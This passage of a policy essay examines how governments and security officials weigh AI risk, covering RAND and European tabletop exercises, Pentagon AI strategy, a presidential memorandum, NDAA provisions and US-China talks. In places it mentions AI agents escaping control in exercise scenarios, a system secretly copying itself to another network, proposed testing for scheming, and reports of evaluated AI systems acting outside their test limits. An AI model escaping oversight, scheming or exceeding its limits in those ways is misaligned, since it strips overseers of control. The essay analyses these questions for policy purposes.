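RAND has also run exercises on more familiar dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed by AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early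 warning, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played a related exercise in groups of 15 to 20. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, to carry out cyberattacks. The players' own government had funded and publicly backed the company that made the model, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The players also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they had to depend on the company's account of how dangerous it was.

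Officials in the exercise spent time debating whether a wave of criminal attacks amounted to a national crisis, and afterwards wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. They would probably hesitate longer over early signs of a loss of control over AI than over an obvious crime wave, because there might be no victims and the AI company might insist that nothing was wrong.

### What senior leaders told OpenAI

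*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), draws on interviews with senior national security leaders. None of them was confident that they could predict the future of AI or that they knew the best course of action. One interviewee, Shanahan, the co-author of IST's foreword, said that decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it could not add four-digit numbers.

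Much of what worried them was more immediate. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, thought AI's effect on the armed forces would depend mainly on how well they absorbed it. Others feared that AI would leave leaders less time to decide, make wars seem to require little sacrifice, or help authoritarian governments watch and manipulate their people. One expert said the problem was a "visceral belief gap" rather than a lack of information, and that officials could close it only by using the technology themselves.

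OpenAI has an interest in some of these conclusions. It sells AI to governments, and Pruet and colleagues argue that national security policy will depend on better information from AI laboratories. The European exercises also suggest that governments need such information. But if officials learn about AI mainly from the companies they may have to restrain, they could come to see the risks as the companies do. Several of IST's respondents shared this worry and wanted the government to be able to test AI systems independently.

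The paper considers how AI could change deterrence, the resources behind national power, and states' understanding of their rivals. It has no separate category for loss of control. Pruet and colleagues chose to write about relations between states, noting that AI companies already give alignment a lot of attention. Their interviews are therefore useful evidence of what preoccupies security leaders, but they reveal little about whether those leaders believe in existential risk.

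### Canada's scenarios

In March 2025 about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, met in Ottawa to discuss what AI might be like by 2030. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, set out the five futures that the participants considered:

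| Scenario | Main danger |
|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | Misuse |
| AI becomes more capable but remains short of AGI | Disruption, and people gradually losing their say in decisions |
| Several powers have superintelligence they can control | Extremely fast and destructive war |
| One power has superintelligence it can control | Global tyranny |
| Nobody can control a superintelligence | An existential threat to humanity |

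As with the CIA's technique for improbable events, people can use this format without first agreeing on a probability. It also separates tyranny from loss of control, two dangers that call for different precautions.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. This rule is far more modest than Cheney's, because a government can plan for something unlikely without treating it as certain. They go further in their recommendations, saying that nobody anywhere should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process has found the global risk tolerable.

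The report does not necessarily reflect the views of all participants, so it does not show that Canadian intelligence officials want a worldwide ban. But one of Canada's most important government offices hosted a day-long discussion that included the possible loss of human control, which is some evidence that officials can consider the subject without embarrassment.

### Stated beliefs and choices under pressure

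The survey and the exercises involved different groups in different years, so nobody can check whether an official's choices in an exercise matched the beliefs they stated in the survey. Comparing the two can still suggest which opinions officials might keep in a crisis.

When IST asked respondents how to balance speed and safety in AI development, 38 per cent wanted an even balance, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed. Shanahan and Reiner describe this as a tilt towards caution, but the group favouring safety was larger than the group favouring speed by only about three people. The race exercise suggests that the middle position would be hard to keep, because an official has to tell the president whether to help the American company go faster.

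Security officials seem to favour international cooperation more in exercises than in surveys. IST's respondents had less confidence in international coordination than in any other way of reducing catastrophic risk, although 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. All four exercise groups facing rogue AI agents said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. Officials may doubt that cooperation works but still turn to it when they see a common enemy and have few other options.

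However, nobody played China in those sessions, so nobody could refuse the offer, suspect a trick or demand something in return. In the exercises Abecassis of MIRI has seen with players representing China, the two sides often chose sabotage.

In the survey, 54 per cent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7 per cent expected it to reduce that risk. The robot insurgency exercise suggests how AI could lead to such an escalation. A week passed before the players learned who was responsible for the insurgency. If they had blamed China during that week and acted on it, they might have started a war with a country whose help they would soon need.

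Participants in the survey and the exercises agree most clearly that governments are unprepared. Survey respondents wrote that no process exists for turning a warning about loss of control into a decision, and exercise players in both America and Europe asked for plans they did not have. Their views are less independent than they appear, because RAND and IST both recruited partly through people who already work on AI policy. But a gap in planning is easier to check than a probability, and a government with a good plan could have shown it to its own officials.

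### What exercises cannot show

An exercise cannot show how likely its scenario is, and Girven accepts that the aim is "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's designers decided that AI agents would escape and gave the players confirmation after a week. The players therefore skipped what may be the hardest step, coming to believe that the danger is real. Real officials might receive contradictory reports for months while the company responsible denied everything.

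Exercises also cannot show what leaders would do when mistakes had real consequences. A player can shut down part of the power grid without harming anyone, but a president would have to think about hospitals, markets and the next election, and might wait for better evidence. A frightened leader with real weapons might also act more rashly than an analyst in a conference room.

Donors who care about AI safety helped pay for this work. Smith and colleagues list Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and longtime funder of existential-risk research, among RAND's supporters. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. Their support may still help explain why anyone was running exercises about rogue AI in early 2025, when few governments would have thought to run them on their own.

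Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario between sessions, so researchers cannot conclude much from differences between the groups. They suggest giving future players a way to identify the attacker quickly. It would be at least as useful to give some groups strong evidence that an AI system was responsible and others weak evidence, without telling either who the attacker was, and to have a second team play China. Researchers could then see how much proof officials need before they stop preparing to fight a rival and start asking for its help.

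## Whether government policy has followed

Players in RAND's exercises accepted that AI agents had escaped because RAND's staff told them so. Governments making policy in 2025 and 2026 had nobody to tell them whether the threat was real. Their decisions are a better test of the four views than speeches are, but only if one considers what else could explain each decision. Defence ministries have long wanted to stay ahead of rivals, keep weapons away from terrorists and buy equipment that works, and any of those aims can lead to a rule that resembles an AI safety measure.

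### A race to adopt AI

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued on 9 January. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" fighting force and describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future. He ordered officials to make the latest commercial models available to users within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law, and officials are to weigh risks as if the country were at war. One of seven priority projects will develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

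The department has adopted generative AI quickly. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the department's main generative AI platform had 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, about half of the three million people who work there.

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which officials often use to mean agreement between offices, and the sentence appears in a passage about how fast the department adopts new tools. The Navy later repeated the comparison in its own AI strategy, and The Decoder takes it to be about AI systems. If that is right, the Pentagon knows about misalignment but worries more about delay. If Hegseth meant coordination, misalignment does not come up. Loss of control, AGI and superintelligence are absent from the strategy.

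For a chatbot that drafts letters, Hegseth may well be right that delay is a greater risk than misalignment. A badly aligned chatbot wastes some time, and a slow department may lose a real advantage. But he doesn't say how capable a system would have to be for misalignment to become the greater danger, and the 30-day rule would bring in much more capable systems on the same terms. The department would then rely mostly on companies' own checks before release to keep a dangerous model out.

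Rivalry is enough to explain the strategy, which partly supports the critics who expect security institutions to start a race. But those critics predicted that officials would seize on the power superintelligence might bring, and Hegseth shows no sign of having superintelligence in mind. He wants to put existing AI to use faster than an enemy can. In that respect he is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, who also think adoption matters more than invention, though they would be unlikely to recommend his approach to risk.

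### Who may forbid a use of AI

The strategy also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days, so that suppliers could not forbid lawful military uses. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with coercive measures that Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls unprecedented.

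The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should set limits on the military's use of AI, and neither of Anthropic's two conditions concerned existential risk. The Pentagon reasonably argued that an elected government should not need a supplier's permission to defend the country. But if the law is the only limit, the law has to be good, and Congress had passed few laws on what the military may do with AI.

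President Trump took the Pentagon's side in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system their missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

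The military has an obvious reason to want a rule that only the government can shut down a company's model, since the company could otherwise do so in the middle of a war. But the same rule would stop a developer from shutting down a model in which it had found a dangerous fault, even though the people who understood the fault best would probably work for the developer.

Bostrom expected governments to nationalise projects that seemed close to superintelligence. The American government has so far set rules for its own use of AI but left companies free to decide what to build.

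### "Steerable and controllable"

The June memorandum also requires AI systems in national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system. Agencies must prioritise research on all four qualities, and intelligence and defence chiefs had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems.

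Two central concerns of AI safety researchers therefore appear in a presidential directive, in engineering terms. But commanders wanted weapons they could control long before anyone worried about superintelligence, so an ordinary desire for reliability explains these requirements just as well. The directive covers systems that national security agencies use, and its public text does not mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control.

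The definitions also suggest that its drafters were thinking of breakdowns. "AI incident response" means dealing with degraded performance or lost or leaked data. An AI system that secretly copied itself to another network might not meet that definition, because it could still be performing well. The term "AI incident response" appears nowhere else in the public text, although Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may go further.

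Outside readers disagreed about the memorandum's direction. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw it and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a turn towards a more cautious, custodial approach. EPIC, an American privacy group, dismissed the passages on rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) emphasises speed and the protection of American models from foreign theft, and this reading is the closest of the three to the text. Trump's stated aim is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary, and he wants the systems to be controllable partly so that the armed forces can rely on them to pursue that advantage.

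The memorandum gives little support to the view that states will treat superintelligence as a problem of deterrence. It requires the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI. A government planning sabotage would need that information, but so would one that only wanted to stay ahead. The memorandum also offers companies help protecting their data centres and vetting their staff. Those measures would make sabotage harder, so they fit Mazarr's resilience scheme better than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, though the memorandum lacks the resilience scheme's promise not to attack. A secret plan for sabotage could exist, but it would not deter a rival that did not know about it.

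### The committee on AGI

Congress has shown more interest in AGI than the Pentagon's leaders have. In December 2025 it passed the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its members must prepare a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. They must also forecast how the technology might develop, study how it would affect military command, and recommend ways to keep people making decisions.

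The section comes closest to addressing loss of control when it requires an assessment of whether humans could override advanced AI that the Pentagon itself uses. Two of the committee's six duties concern adversaries and their AI, but none concerns a system that escapes from an American company and acts on no one's behalf. The members could consider that danger under their general duty to reduce risk, but they could also meet every requirement without discussing it.

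Existential-risk reasoning probably had some influence on Section 1535. U.S. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed the committee in a 2025 bill, which called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation counts the section among its policy successes and presents it as preparation for future AI risks. Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies whether AI systems deceive their makers, proposed that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies test models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Its *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) describes the proposal, under which the agencies would compare the results with failure rates fixed in advance. Section 1535 does not require such tests.

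But a senator concerned only about China could also have voted for the committee. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee and suggested that it look at competition with China. The provision is still the best evidence in American policy that security institutions can plan for this kind of risk, because it makes senior officers responsible for thinking about a technology that does not exist yet.

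The committee's analysis may be shallow. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that it has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. By the end of June, they had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up, although the deadline was 1 April. The Pentagon did not have to announce it, so this is weak evidence that the deadline was missed. The committee also expires at the end of 2027, more than four years before the median respondent in the IST survey expected AGI.

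Another section of the act requires the Pentagon to assess the AI models it uses, but gives it until June 2027 to finish the assessment method and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A model that entered service in January 2026 could therefore be in use for two years before anyone had to assess it by that method. Basumallik and colleagues add that the definition of a major system excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and systems still confined to research and testing. These groups may include some of the most powerful systems, and if an AI system did escape control, it might well do so during research, before it had 500 users.

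### Keeping AI away from nuclear launch

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the next defence act on 10 June 2026. The draft would forbid using AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene, shut them down and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

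These rules deal directly with losing control of a weapon, but not with an AI system that escapes from a laboratory. A legal ban would restrain the people who design nuclear command systems, not the escaped AI, but it would leave less automatic machinery for a rogue AI to seize. The ban would not stop officers from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to prohibit in a separate bill, or stop a president from ordering a launch because of a false warning from an AI system.

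The events behind the draft had little to do with superintelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects the draft to the Anthropic dispute, while Liang connects it to wider unease in the Senate about the Pentagon's new policies. Members of both parties had already proposed a nuclear ban in 2023. President Biden's 2024 guidance on AI in national security also told agencies not to take humans out of decisions on nuclear weapons, but Trump's June memorandum cancelled that guidance. Wanting a person to be responsible for starting a nuclear war is reason enough for the ban, which could reduce existential risk even if its supporters did not have that in mind.

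The record of failures may prove the more useful measure for planners. Estimates of the risk of losing control of AI lack past cases to draw on, and recorded near misses would supply some, much as reports of near collisions help make flying safer. Narayanan and Kapoor also want AI accidents reported, so the measure has support both from people who accept the argument about existential risk and from people who reject it.

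Under the same Senate draft, the Pentagon would have to prepare to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed", according to the defence industry news site Breaking Defense (2026), so senators were not trying to slow the military's use of AI. The office that would check whether autonomous weapons work as intended faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House version is less specific and leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. Neither version had become law by early December.

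### A change of tone in the autumn

Over the summer, AI systems that developers and government testers were evaluating acted outside the limits of their tests and interfered with real websites and software projects. President Trump was unmoved at first, and on 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three days later, Scripps News explained those fears to a general audience. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reported that people in the industry thought AI could exterminate humanity within the decade.

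On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The choice of leader is more informative than the name. Clayton's office coordinates agencies that mostly study foreign governments and groups, so it is well placed to find out what China is building, but it has no general power to inspect American companies. A body with authority over the laboratories would make more sense if the main worry were losing control of AI developed in California.

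In early November, Trump said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. This resembles Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, in which each country would hold back if the other did. But it was only a remark, and Trump soon qualified it. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quotes him telling foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He might accept a bargain with Beijing while refusing to regulate companies at home, though it is hard to see how he could keep a bargain about what laboratories build without regulating them.

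The defence press changed its emphasis over the year. In January, Defense One, an American news site for defence professionals, covered the Pentagon's strategy under the headline *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Grok is the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI. In September, Gettel's *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress* (2026) treated the date of AGI as something that readers of a defence journal need to estimate in order to govern AGI well. Defense One's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), published on the day Trump spoke against regulation, reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

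Officers who follow this coverage now read that superintelligence could arrive within the next one or two budget cycles. That removes one of the obstacles Bostrom described in 2014, when intelligence agencies had little reason to look for it. They still cannot tell from the coverage whether to fear the machine or the country that builds it, and an early date makes both fears more urgent.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

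The United States and China discussed AI at two summits that autumn. Axios covered the September summit in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the November summit in Shenzhen, and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports a further American claim about that summit.

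| Subject | What the governments said |
|---|---|
| Regular talks on AI and a channel for AI incidents | The United States announced both after the September summit |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump said in November that he and President Xi agreed some were needed, but gave no details |
| Human control of AI | The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |
| Humans in military decisions | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that people must always be involved, but no written statement from the talks included this |

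The incident channel is the most practical of these. Every group in RAND's exercise on rogue AI wanted a way to talk to China before an emergency, and in December the head of MI6 called for hotlines with China. A government could want a channel because it fears losing control of AI, or because it fears that either side might mistake an accident for an attack. The second fear led Washington and Moscow to set up their hotline in 1963. Defenders of MAIM also want rivals to be able to talk, so supporting a channel does not commit a government to one view over another.

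The reported agreement on military decisions may change very little. The Pentagon's existing rules require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, says a person can meet this requirement by deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Neither army would have to change much if that counts as human involvement. If people had to approve every strike, both would probably have to give up weapons they are developing, and it would be surprising if they had agreed to that without writing it down.

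China's phrase is broader, since "always under human control" could cover civilian AI as well as weapons. If both governments meant it as a promise to humanity, it would be an early step towards macrosecuritization, the treatment of AI as a threat to everyone, but a state worried only about its rival would also have had good reason to make the same promise. None of the reported points includes inspections or limits on what laboratories may build, so each country can make the promise and go on developing AI as fast as before.
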